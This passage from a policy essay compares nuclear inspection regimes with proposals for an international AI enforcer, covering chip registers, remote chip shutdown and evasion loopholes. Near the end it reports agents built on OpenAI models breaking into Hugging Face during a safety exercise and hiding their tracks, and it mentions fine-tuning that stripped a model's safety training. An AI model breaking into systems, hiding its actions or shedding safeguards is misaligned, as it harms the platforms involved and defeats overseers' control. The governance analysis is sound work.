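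The two countries accepted equal duties partly because they valued chemical weapons less than nuclear ones. Troops in protective suits can survive a gas attack, old shells leak, and both countries still had nuclear weapons to deter their enemies. In 1985, the United States Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of its country's stock. Chemical companies supported the treaty because it restricts trade with countries that stay out.

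On paper, the convention also provides the strongest inspection right in any of these treaties. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council (31 members) vote against it within 12 hours, whereas the IAEA needs a majority vote to press for a visit.

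In nearly thirty years, no government has asked for a challenge inspection. An accuser may have to expose its intelligence sources, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state looks innocent and the accuser looks foolish. The accused state may retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. It can also cover equipment and keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, which is long enough to remove a lot of evidence.

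The strongest members also made exceptions for themselves. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. After Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, Britain accused Russia of keeping a secret nerve-agent programme. The OPCW confirmed the identity of the poison. Russia denied having such a programme, and Britain did not ask for a challenge inspection.

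Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and declared a stock of about 1,300 tonnes. Its forces used chemical weapons again after inspectors had supervised the removal of that stock. The convention exempts no state, but Syria still had a protector in the Security Council. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN team that had been identifying those responsible for chemical attacks. The convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, in 2021.

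### Euratom: compulsory checks in France

France must let European inspectors check all its civilian nuclear material, although the IAEA can inspect only the places France offers. This duty comes from the 1957 Euratom Treaty, which directs the European Commission to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use. The Commission's inspectors can access places, data and people at any time. If an operator refuses, the Commission can ask the European Court of Justice to order the inspection.

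The Commission can punish a company directly, without going through the Security Council. It can give a warning, take away the company's nuclear material, or put the company under administration for up to four months. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration after undeclared nuclear material went from its plant to the United States. It has also acted against a nuclear-weapon state, ordering Britain in 2004 to produce a plan for accounting properly for the material in an old storage pond at Sellafield, whose contents inspectors could not see.

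France agreed to Euratom inspections before it had a bomb. It wanted European money and partners for its nuclear industry, as well as checks on West Germany. In July 1956 the French parliament insisted that the treaty leave the country free to make nuclear weapons. Article 84 therefore exempts material for defence from inspection once operators are processing it specially for that purpose or have placed it in a military establishment.

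Euratom checks whether holders use nuclear material as they declared, so it does not ban bombs. In 2005, in a case about a British naval training reactor, the Court of Justice confirmed that the Euratom treaty does not apply to military uses. A member can also leave, as Britain did in 2020. Even so, Euratom inspectors cover nearly all of France's separated plutonium, while Russia's larger stock is under no safeguards.

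### New START: inspection between equals

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011, let each country inspect the other's nuclear weapons. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, the hosts opened it, and the inspectors counted the warheads under covers that hid their design. They also used radiation detectors to check that objects the hosts declared non-nuclear were not nuclear. Together the two countries carried out 328 inspections.

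The United States and Russia accepted inspection under New START because each could inspect the other in return. A government that can count the other side's missiles does not have to plan for the worst case. Neither country had to trust an international body whose staff come from countries without nuclear weapons. An earlier treaty, START I, went further and stationed inspectors permanently outside missile factories.

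Reciprocity also meant that either country could end the inspections. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, according to Wasil and colleagues. The treaty's joint commission could decide only by consensus, so it could not make Russia comply. The treaty expired in February 2026, ending the right to inspect. Even while inspections were running, New START did not bind China or cover warheads in storage, short-range nuclear weapons, or the plutonium and uranium that could be used to make new ones.

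### Whether exemption is the price

Strong states do not always demand an exemption. The United States and Russia accepted the same duties as everyone else under the Chemical Weapons Convention because they were ready to give up those weapons. In 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was ready to give up nuclear weapons, and a treaty that required it would have had no superpower members. Some exemption for their arsenals was therefore probably unavoidable.

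Equal treatment can also mean that nobody is inspected. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds all its members to the same ban but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the work. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, partly to protect its companies' trade secrets. Inspecting some states thoroughly gives more protection than inspecting none, although it is less fair.

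The size of the NPT's exemption is harder to justify. Euratom exempts a nuclear-weapon state's military activities and covers the rest of its nuclear industry, whereas the NPT exempts the whole state. Johnson's 1967 offer suggests that the United States could have accepted a rule closer to Euratom's, with an exclusion for national security. The Soviet Union refused inspection of even its civilian plants at the time, so exempting those plants was probably necessary to get the Soviet signature but not the American one.

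## The dispute over unequal treatment

To keep their own exemption, the superpowers had to offer the other members something for accepting full inspection. Governments have argued ever since about whether the five nuclear-weapon states delivered what was offered.

### What each side promised

Article II of the NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states to give up nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. Article VI commits every member "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on an early end to the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

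These promises are hard to compare because inspectors check only one side's. A member without nuclear weapons must bring its safeguards agreement into force within 18 months of starting negotiations. Article VI sets no deadline or warhead limit and provides for no inspections. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must both hold disarmament negotiations and conclude them. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested bombs in the 1940s and 1950s, sued Britain on that basis. In 2016 the judges split evenly, and the court's president used his casting vote to dismiss the case, on the ground that the two governments had no legal dispute before the suit was filed.

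Many governments objected to the NPT's unequal terms from the start. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Its first term was 25 years, so members could threaten not to renew it. They gave up that threat in 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely in exchange for political promises on disarmament and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, but set no deadline.

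The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. In January 2025 it had 12,241, according to figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is a fall of more than four-fifths, but the cuts began almost two decades after the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed, came mostly from deals between Washington and Moscow, and have nearly stopped. The five nuclear-weapon states can fairly claim to have reduced their arsenals, but they have done little to show that they intend to give them up.

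### The complaints and who makes them

India objected while the treaty was still a draft. In 1965, it and other non-aligned governments pressed for a UN resolution that asked for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between states with and without nuclear weapons. Indian officials later called the treaty "nuclear apartheid". The best-known statement of this argument is a 1998 essay in *Foreign Affairs* by Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister and later foreign minister, published a few months after India's nuclear tests. He argued that the treaty's 1995 extension had permanently legitimized five countries' arsenals, and that if deterrence kept the peace in Europe, nobody could explain why it should not do so in Asia.

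Singh was right that the treaty's date test has no moral basis, since it only reflects which states already had the bomb when the negotiators finished. But his argument supports either disarmament for everyone or weapons for more states, and India chose weapons for itself. It also doesn't justify letting inspectors see less in India than in Japan. Since 2016 India has been asking to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which would give it a say over other countries' nuclear trade.

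The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, complains chiefly about Israel. Its members want Israel to join the NPT without conditions and put Dimona under comprehensive safeguards, and want other governments to stop nuclear trade with Israel until it does. They have lost most of the IAEA votes on the subject. Arab governments say they agreed to the indefinite extension of the NPT in return for the 1995 resolution on the Middle East, which they say has not been carried out. Egypt has gone furthest, refusing the Additional Protocol and staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention because it says it will not take on more duties while Israel remains outside the NPT.

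Brazil also refuses the protocol, for a different stated reason. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy rules out any addition to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers make progress on their own disarmament. Brazilian officials add that their constitution already forbids nuclear weapons, that the IAEA safeguards all their nuclear material, and that a joint agency with Argentina has inspected both countries since the early 1990s.

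Brazil also has practical reasons for refusing the Additional Protocol. In 2004 it kept inspectors from fully seeing the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it was protecting trade secrets, until the Agency accepted a compromise. Its navy developed those centrifuges and is working on a nuclear-powered submarine, and the protocol would open more of that research to outsiders. Refusing has had few consequences for Brazil, since the Nuclear Suppliers Group accepts its arrangement with Argentina in place of the protocol. These interests make it hard to tell whether Brazil would sign if the five nuclear-weapon states disarmed.

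The waiver that let India buy foreign reactors and fuel drew complaints from within the NPT's membership. In 1995 the treaty's members had agreed that new nuclear supplies should go only to countries with comprehensive safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 2008 the suppliers, all NPT members, made an exception for India, which had refused both. Critics said this rewarded India for staying out of the treaty, while countries such as South Africa, which had opened everything to inspection, got nothing extra.

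In the eighteen years since the waiver, no country has left the treaty to seek terms like India's, although critics feared that other governments would. India's position was hard to match. It had waited 34 years after its first test, had a huge market to offer, and appealed to Washington as a counterweight to China. Pakistan asked for the same deal and did not get it. The waiver probably did more harm by giving reluctant governments an argument against accepting new duties, although Brazil already had doubts about the protocol before the waiver.

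### What defenders of the arrangement say

One defence of unequal treatment is that some inspection is better than none. This is plainly true of Pakistan's power reactors, which the government would not otherwise have opened to inspectors. The argument is weaker for the 2008 waiver for India, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group could have asked for more in return.

Defenders also argue that the treaty worked partly because it was unequal. They say that few other states would have joined without the great powers, and that superpower pressure, which Coe and Vaynman call collusion, depended on the superpowers being members. West Germany and Japan also gave up the bomb under American protection, which depended on the United States keeping its own nuclear weapons.

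The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, gives some idea of what an equal alternative to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would look like. It bans nuclear weapons for every member, and more than 70 states have joined. None of them has nuclear weapons, and neither Japan nor any member of NATO has joined. The states that were angriest about the lack of disarmament under Article VI of the NPT wrote the new treaty but also stayed in the NPT.

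The most important defence of unequal treatment is that few countries have the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s, and today nine do. Only North Korea has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no country has made nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. But North Korea and Iraq hid weapons work while they were members.

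Robert Einhorn, a former American non-proliferation official, says in Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear non proliferation treaty* that there is "much to celebrate". He lists the norm against proliferation, export controls, IAEA monitoring and the threat of sanctions. His claim is hard to assess because, as his list shows, several things restrained governments at once, and some governments never wanted the bomb.

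### A statistical test of the treaty

According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of 13 statistical studies associated NPT membership with less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The main obstacle to measuring the treaty's effect is that governments choose whether to join. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 80 have no interest in a bomb and 20 would like one. All 80 join the treaty, and so do 10 of the 20. If the treaty has no effect and one in ten of the interested countries starts a weapons programme each year, the annual rate is one in 90 among members (1.1 per cent) and one in 10 among non-members (10 per cent). The treaty would appear to be a powerful restraint even though it had no effect.

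The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They treated each country in each year as one observation and estimated, from the country's circumstances, how likely it was to have ratified the NPT. They then paired similar observations in which one country was a member and the other was not. In the example above, this would mean comparing the 10 interested members with the 10 interested non-members.

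In the matched sample, a country outside the treaty had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a country inside it. The study also found that members were less likely to acquire the bomb.

Matching works only if researchers can observe what makes countries different, and governments have strong reasons to hide an interest in nuclear weapons. A country may also join the treaty under one leader and regret it under the next. Few countries have built a bomb, and the start and end dates of secret programmes are uncertain, so recoding a few cases can change the results. CSIS concludes that the treaty's effect may be impossible to isolate, but rates Fuhrmann and Lupu's study as the most credible statistical answer so far. The study's own checks suggest that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse its finding.

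That is good evidence that treaty membership restrained some governments, but weaker evidence that it cut the risk by five-sixths. It does not settle the dispute over inequality, because every non-nuclear-weapon state in the data belonged either to the same unequal treaty or to none. The comparison therefore cannot show how a more equal treaty would have performed.

### The attacks on Iran

Since 2025 the dispute has centred on Iran, an NPT member. Israel and the United States, which both have nuclear weapons, have bombed Iranian nuclear plants that were under IAEA inspection. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes the sequence of events.

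| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iranian nuclear sites; the United States strikes three of them on 22 June |
| End of June 2025 | The Agency, which stopped inspecting when the attacks began, decides to withdraw all its inspectors |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation |
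| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the Agency agree in Cairo on steps to resume inspections |
| 20 November 2025 | The Board demands regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran cancels the Cairo agreement |
| 28 February 2026 | Israel and the United States attack again, and inspections stop |
| 1–3 June 2026 | Inspectors return to the Bushehr power plant only |

The June 2025 attacks damaged seven declared plants that had held nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The Agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the attacks began. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The Agency has seen satellite images of regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored some of this material. Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board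 in June 2026 that the Agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera records that lets inspectors vouch for material between visits (IAEA 2026). Inspectors who return will have to find the material and measure it again.

Iran says that attacks and the threat of more have made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The Agency replies that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its agreement. Iran's argument has some force at bombed sites, where entry may be dangerous or impossible, but less elsewhere. The June 2025 attacks left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities unaffected, and Iran let inspectors into some of these in the following months. Between the second round of attacks and early June 2026, however, Bushehr was the only one of these they visited. The agreement also requires a report on Iran's nuclear material,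 which Iran could have sent without letting inspectors in.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Council is unlikely to act, since Russia and China can veto any resolution. The Council also has fewer penalties to threaten, because its earlier sanctions, suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal, came back into force in 2025.

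Inspectors have not returned since the referral. In mid-November the Agency reported that it could not determine whether Iran had diverted any declared nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran, China and Russia told the Board that full inspections could resume only once the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible assurances against new ones, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* from Al-Manar, which belongs to Hezbollah, an ally of Iran. Grossi instead proposed "gradual, technical steps", according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

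Iranian politicians have called for leaving the NPT, and members of parliament began preparing a bill to do so in June 2025. In November 2026 Iran was still a member, and it cited the Bushehr inspections as proof of good faith. If Iran left, its comprehensive agreement would end, and refusing inspections, which is now a breach, would become lawful. Leaving would also give Israel and the United States a new argument for attacking.

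The attacks may do more lasting damage through the lesson other governments draw from them. Iran was bombed although it had accepted inspectors, while North Korea, which expelled them and built a bomb, has not been attacked. Iranian media also claim that the Agency's warnings before each round of attacks helped the attackers to justify them, and a government that believes this will hesitate to tell inspectors more than it must. However, the Board had just found that Iran had failed for years to explain undeclared material, and a member that had answered those questions would have been harder to portray as a threat. No other member has left since the attacks, but governments may take years to act on this lesson.

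### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members review the treaty about every five years. They met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, between the second round of attacks and the Board's vote, and failed for the third time in a row to agree on a document. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put his final draft forward because he knew it would fail.

The United States insisted that the draft say Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected this line and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded plants. Russia and China then opposed an American proposal to rescue the section on improving the review process. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026)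 identifies the Iran conflict as the main cause of the conference's failure, but suggests that another dispute might have had the same effect.

By then the nuclear-weapon states had weakened the disarmament section. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments, although they disagreed about almost everything else. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the removed items, including criticism of growing arsenals, a successor to New START, a halt to making bomb material, and the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Other members kept a call for the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests.

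Speaking for the New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa), Ireland complained afterwards that the five nuclear-weapon states had shown too little flexibility while many other states had shown a great deal. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, objected that three conferences in a row had failed to agree on a single substantive sentence about disarmament. But the dispute over disarmament does not seem to have decided the outcome. Viet said more than one section still caused difficulty but singled out the line on Iran, and the United States said it would have accepted the final draft.

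The two earlier review conferences also failed over regional disputes. In 2015 the United States blocked a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues. Arab governments would find that advice difficult to follow, because their regional issue is Israel's exemption.

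### Whether inequality weakens compliance

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters after the conference that the five nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume that others would keep their non-proliferation duties if the five neglected Article VI. The record only partly supports her warning.

All non-nuclear-weapon states have been bound by the same unequal treaty, so inequality alone cannot explain why a handful cheated and the rest did not. Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea, the main cases of secret work inside the NPT, all had authoritarian governments and powerful enemies. Iran's secret work began in the 1980s, during a war in which Iraq attacked it with chemical weapons. The governments that complain most about Article VI have mostly kept their own promises, and the Board has never reported any member of the New Agenda Coalition to the Security Council.

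Inequality seems to matter more when governments decide whether to accept new duties. Even then, it is rarely their only reason.

| State | What it did | Its complaint about inequality | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined the NPT | The treaty legitimises five arsenals | Rivalry with China, which has the bomb |
| Egypt | Refuses the Additional Protocol | Israel remains outside the NPT | Fear of Israel's arsenal; wish for a bargaining chip |
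| Brazil | Refuses the Additional Protocol | The nuclear powers have not disarmed | Centrifuge secrets; naval programme |
| Iran | Ended most inspections | Two nuclear-armed states attacked it | Fear of new attacks; unexplained past work |
| North Korea | Left the NPT in 2003 | Slight; it mainly blamed American hostility | Exposure of its secret work |

Most governments have accepted the Additional Protocol even though they knew the five nuclear-weapon states had written less demanding versions for themselves. By mid-2025, 44 states with comprehensive agreements still had no protocol in force, but many of these are small countries with little nuclear material, probably held back more by paperwork than by objections of principle. The absence of Brazil and Egypt matters more, because Brazil enriches uranium and Egypt is building its first power reactors.

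The 1990s are poor evidence for either side of the dispute over whether disarmament encourages compliance. Arsenals shrank fastest in that decade, and South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and Ukraine joined the treaty, while members extended it and approved the Additional Protocol. But the end of the Cold War reduced both the arsenals and many countries' reasons for wanting a bomb, and Iran and North Korea continued their secret work throughout.

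In the Middle East the two causes can hardly be separated, because the uninspected arsenal belongs to a neighbour. Egypt objects to Israel's exemption partly because Israel's bombs could reach Cairo. Even if the United States had put all its civilian plants under full safeguards in 1970, Egypt would have had the same objection, and Iran the same reason to fear an attack in 2025.

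## Whether an AI enforcer could exempt the leading powers

Egypt borders Israel, whose nuclear arsenal is closed to international inspectors. Most countries would be in a similar position if an international body policed advanced AI everywhere except where companies build the strongest systems. No such body exists, but several people have drafted plans for one, usually with the IAEA and the NPT in mind. Few of them say plainly whether the United States and China would be exempt from mandatory inspections, as the five nuclear-weapon states are under the NPT.

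### What published proposals ask of leading states

An AI enforcer would be an international institution with a narrow mandate to detect and stop prohibited AI development or use. It would go further than the IAEA, which can report a breach but cannot end it. Some designs automate part of this work, using mechanisms built into chips or AI systems that look for violations.

Most proposals start from chips, for much the same reason that safeguards start from nuclear material. A developer makes a new model in a training run, which takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, and the strongest models have generally needed the largest runs. The buildings that house so many chips, and their power lines, are hard to hide. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps it takes.

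Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes two linked institutions. The "IAEA for AI" would write safety standards for the largest training runs, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. It would first check easy things, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Later it might send coded queries to randomly chosen chips. A chip's response time would show only whether it was busy. Visits to data centres would come last. The "NPT for AI" would be an agreement among chip-producing countries not to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

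Belfield thinks this threat would work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state could not get around a ban by stockpiling them. The supply chain for AI chips is also narrow. Many steps depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers.

The scheme formally exempts nobody, but its penalty is the loss of chips, and nobody could easily impose that on the United States. American companies design most of the chips, and American protection matters to Taiwan, where factories make them. Belfield also thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. An agency without China would leave it outside the system, much as India and Pakistan are outside the NPT.

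Wasil and colleagues suggest another way to accommodate strong states. They observe that security agreements often give advanced countries extra power, as the IAEA does with reserved Board seats, and expect AI institutions to face pressure to do the same. Extra votes are a much smaller concession than exemption from inspection. The IAEA's leading members received both, but an institution can reserve seats for strong states without exempting them.

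Other proposals would set limits for everyone. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a ban on training above an agreed amount of computation. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add ways to enforce such a cap, including chips that stop after a set number of operations and a global register of chip owners.

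The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has turned towards policy since 2023. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains MIRI's fear that companies will build systems smarter than people before anyone knows how to make them safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI's governance team, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training, including their own.

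MIRI's team calls its numerical limits guesses and says a real agreement might leave such details out, as the NPT left inspection procedures to each country's talks with the IAEA. Drafting a treaty this way is sensible, but it also let the nuclear-weapon states and India write their own Additional Protocols. A treaty that gave every member the same duties could still let the strongest members negotiate lighter checks.

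### Critics of the nuclear model

Several writers on AI governance think the nuclear model has this fault built in. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, graded six oversight arrangements against standards from political theory. He rated the IAEA "strong" on accountability, because inspectors can measure material and report what they find, but "strained" on whether people can contest the decisions that affect them. He points out that the Security Council's five permanent members have nuclear weapons while prohibiting others from acquiring them, and that their vetoes can protect allies. Rost acknowledges that the grades are one analyst's judgement, but the record of Syria and North Korea supports his point about vetoes.

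Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Some propose clubs of technologically advanced states, which she warns risk deepening the divide between countries. She also cites Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected it because it would have locked in the American lead, and that a similar AI plan would look no fairer to rivals. They also argue that the superpowers could agree on the NPT only once each was vulnerable to the other.

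Another work in her review, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, proposes an "NPT+" that would accept a limited spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use and give everyone else a share of the benefits. That might make the inequality easier to bear, but it wouldn't put inspectors in the leading states.

### Three nuclear templates applied to AI

Each way in which the IAEA treats a state more lightly has a possible AI version.

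| Nuclear template | AI version | What the enforcer could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A class of exempt states, as in the NPT | The United States and China are exempt; everyone else accepts full inspection | Large data centres, chip purchases and training runs in all other states | The developers of most of the strongest models |
| Item-specific agreements | Rules cover only supplied chips or models, and whatever a state makes with them | Where the listed chips are and what they compute | Home-made chips, and copies of models that nobody listed |
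| Voluntary offers | A government lists civilian data centres and the enforcer selects some | What happens at the selected sites | Unlisted sites, and any work a company moves to them |

Item-specific rules would be easier to apply to chips than to uranium in some ways. Belfield describes a register that gives each advanced chip an identity number and records every owner. An inspector could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the reply, since a late reply suggests that someone has moved the chip. Remote enforcement is more drastic, because the chip would slow down or stop unless another party kept sending it a signed permission.

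The rules for what a state makes with listed items would be harder to apply to AI. If a fifth of a reactor's fissionable fuel is under safeguards, the IAEA safeguards a fifth of the plutonium the reactor produces. But if a state trained a model on a mixture of imported and home-made chips, and the imported ones did a fifth of the computation, an enforcer couldn't monitor just a fifth of the model. It would have to cover the whole model as soon as any listed chip had been used in training, or set a threshold that a developer could stay just below.

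Full coverage would have a loophole too. The state could use its imported chips for ordinary business and train its most dangerous model on home-made ones, just as imported uranium frees Indian uranium for uninspected reactors. Unlike a listed reactor, a model is also easy to move, because anyone with access to its weights (the numbers that a training run produces) can copy them and send them over the internet.

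In principle, supplier conditions could apply to the United States too, just as Australian and Canadian conditions on uranium applied to France. Taiwan, which makes the chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them, could require American buyers to accept checks. They probably won't, because they depend on the United States for defence.

Under the voluntary template, the American government might list commercial data centres and leave out those it judged to have direct national security significance. The enforcer would learn how to inspect the most advanced sites, and could put rival cloud companies in different countries under the same burden, as the IAEA does with enrichment plants in western Europe. But a company can move a training job to an unlisted data centre without moving any chips, and the selected site would still pass its inspection, whereas a state that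 takes plutonium out of a selected plant leaves a gap in the plant's accounts.

### How much risk would remain

A simple formula helps to compare these arrangements. Let *s* be a state's share of the world's AI risk, and *c* the fraction of that risk which the enforcer would find and stop. The remaining risk, *R*, is the sum over all states:

*R* = Σ *s* × (1 − *c*)

Whether an AI enforcer could exempt the leading powers depends heavily on where the danger comes from. If it comes from the most capable systems as developers train and test them, computing power is a reasonable guide to each state's share of it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. About three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters was in the United States and about 15 per cent in China, which leaves about 10 per cent for everyone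 else. These figures are rough, because Epoch's data set contains only a minority of the world's large clusters and counts them by location, not ownership. The shares have probably shifted since.

If the danger comes from spread instead, it depends on how many governments, companies and criminals get hold of a capable system. For that case, the table assigns 5 per cent of the risk each to the United States and China, and 90 per cent to other countries. These shares and all the coverage figures are invented to illustrate how the arrangements compare.

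| Arrangement | Coverage in the US | Coverage in China | Coverage elsewhere | Remaining risk if danger comes from the frontier | Remaining risk if danger comes from spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| US and China exempt | 0% | 0% | 90% | 91% | 19% |
| Rules on supplied chips only | 0% | 20% | 80% | 89% | 27% |
| Voluntary offers by the US and China | 20% | 20% | 90% | 73% | 17% |
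| US and China check each other, nobody else inspected | 50% | 50% | 0% | 55% | 95% |
| Equal rules with protected secrets | 70% | 70% | 90% | 28% | 12% |

For the second row, the frontier figure is 75 + 15 + (10 × 0.1) = 91. If the danger comes from the frontier, an enforcer that exempts the two leaders removes only 9 per cent of it, even if it removes 90 per cent of the danger in every other country. If the danger comes from spread, the same enforcer removes 81 per cent. Exempting the five nuclear-weapon states made some sense because the NPT was meant to prevent spread.

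Equal rules look better in both columns, but the two leaders may not accept them. Suppose both would certainly join a treaty that exempted them but would join an equal one only with probability *p*, and a refusal would mean no enforcer. If the danger comes from the frontier, trying for equal rules leaves an expected risk of 100 − 72*p*, which is below the 91 left by the exempting treaty whenever *p* is more than one in eight. If the danger comes from spread, the expected risk is 100 − 88*p*, and *p* would have to exceed 92 per cent to make the attempt worthwhile. If half the danger comes from each source, *p* would have to exceed 56 per cent.

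So negotiators who mainly fear the next generation of models should hold out for equal rules, even if they are unlikely to get them, while those who mainly fear terrorists with today's models should accept an exemption for the leading powers. There is evidence for both fears. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their tracks. That danger arose at a leading American developer. For the second fear, Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. Anyone with a copy of a capable model might try something similar.

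The spread column also makes exemption look better than it is. The formula treats each state's risk as separate, but a model that a company in an exempt state publishes, or that a thief copies, becomes a risk everywhere. Suppose 30 of the 90 points of risk elsewhere come from models first built in the United States or China, and an enforcer can stop that risk only at the source. With both states exempt, the remaining risk rises from 19 to 46 per cent (10 + 30 + 6), compared with 18 per cent under equal rules. Plutonium in an American store cannot be copied, so the NPT's drafters did not have this problem.

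### Why a fixed cut-off date is harder

The NPT could define its exempt class in one line because a nuclear explosion is a public, unmistakable event. The cutoff date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so no government could rush to qualify.

An AI treaty could backdate its test in the same way, and the obvious test is a training run above a certain size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on what developers report or agree to show, and that none of them can independently verify how much computation a run used. Without such verification, a government could overstate its largest run to join the exempt class or understate it to avoid scrutiny.

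The test would also go out of date in two opposite ways. Ansari reports that the computation behind the largest models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a limit set at the frontier would be a sixteenth of the frontier two years later. Al Ramiah and colleagues stress that better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. They suggest lowering the limit whenever a model matches an earlier one on a broad set of tests using less computation. The first trend is a reason to raise the limit and the second is a reason to lower it, so an international conference would have to settle the balance again every year or so.

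Open models, whose weights anyone may download, make the cut-off weaker still. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by a matter of months. If an AI treaty had exempted the states that had reached a certain level of AI ability by a certain day, people in most other states could have downloaded a model of that level within a year or so. Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly. Five states had tested a bomb by 1967, and nine countries have one almost sixty years later.

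Negotiators could avoid the difficulty by naming the exempt states, but Britain and France, which both have serious AI developers, would ask why they were not on the list. A moving test, such as being within six months of the best model, would answer that complaint but give every country with enough money a reason to race to the frontier to escape inspection.

### The case for exempting the leaders

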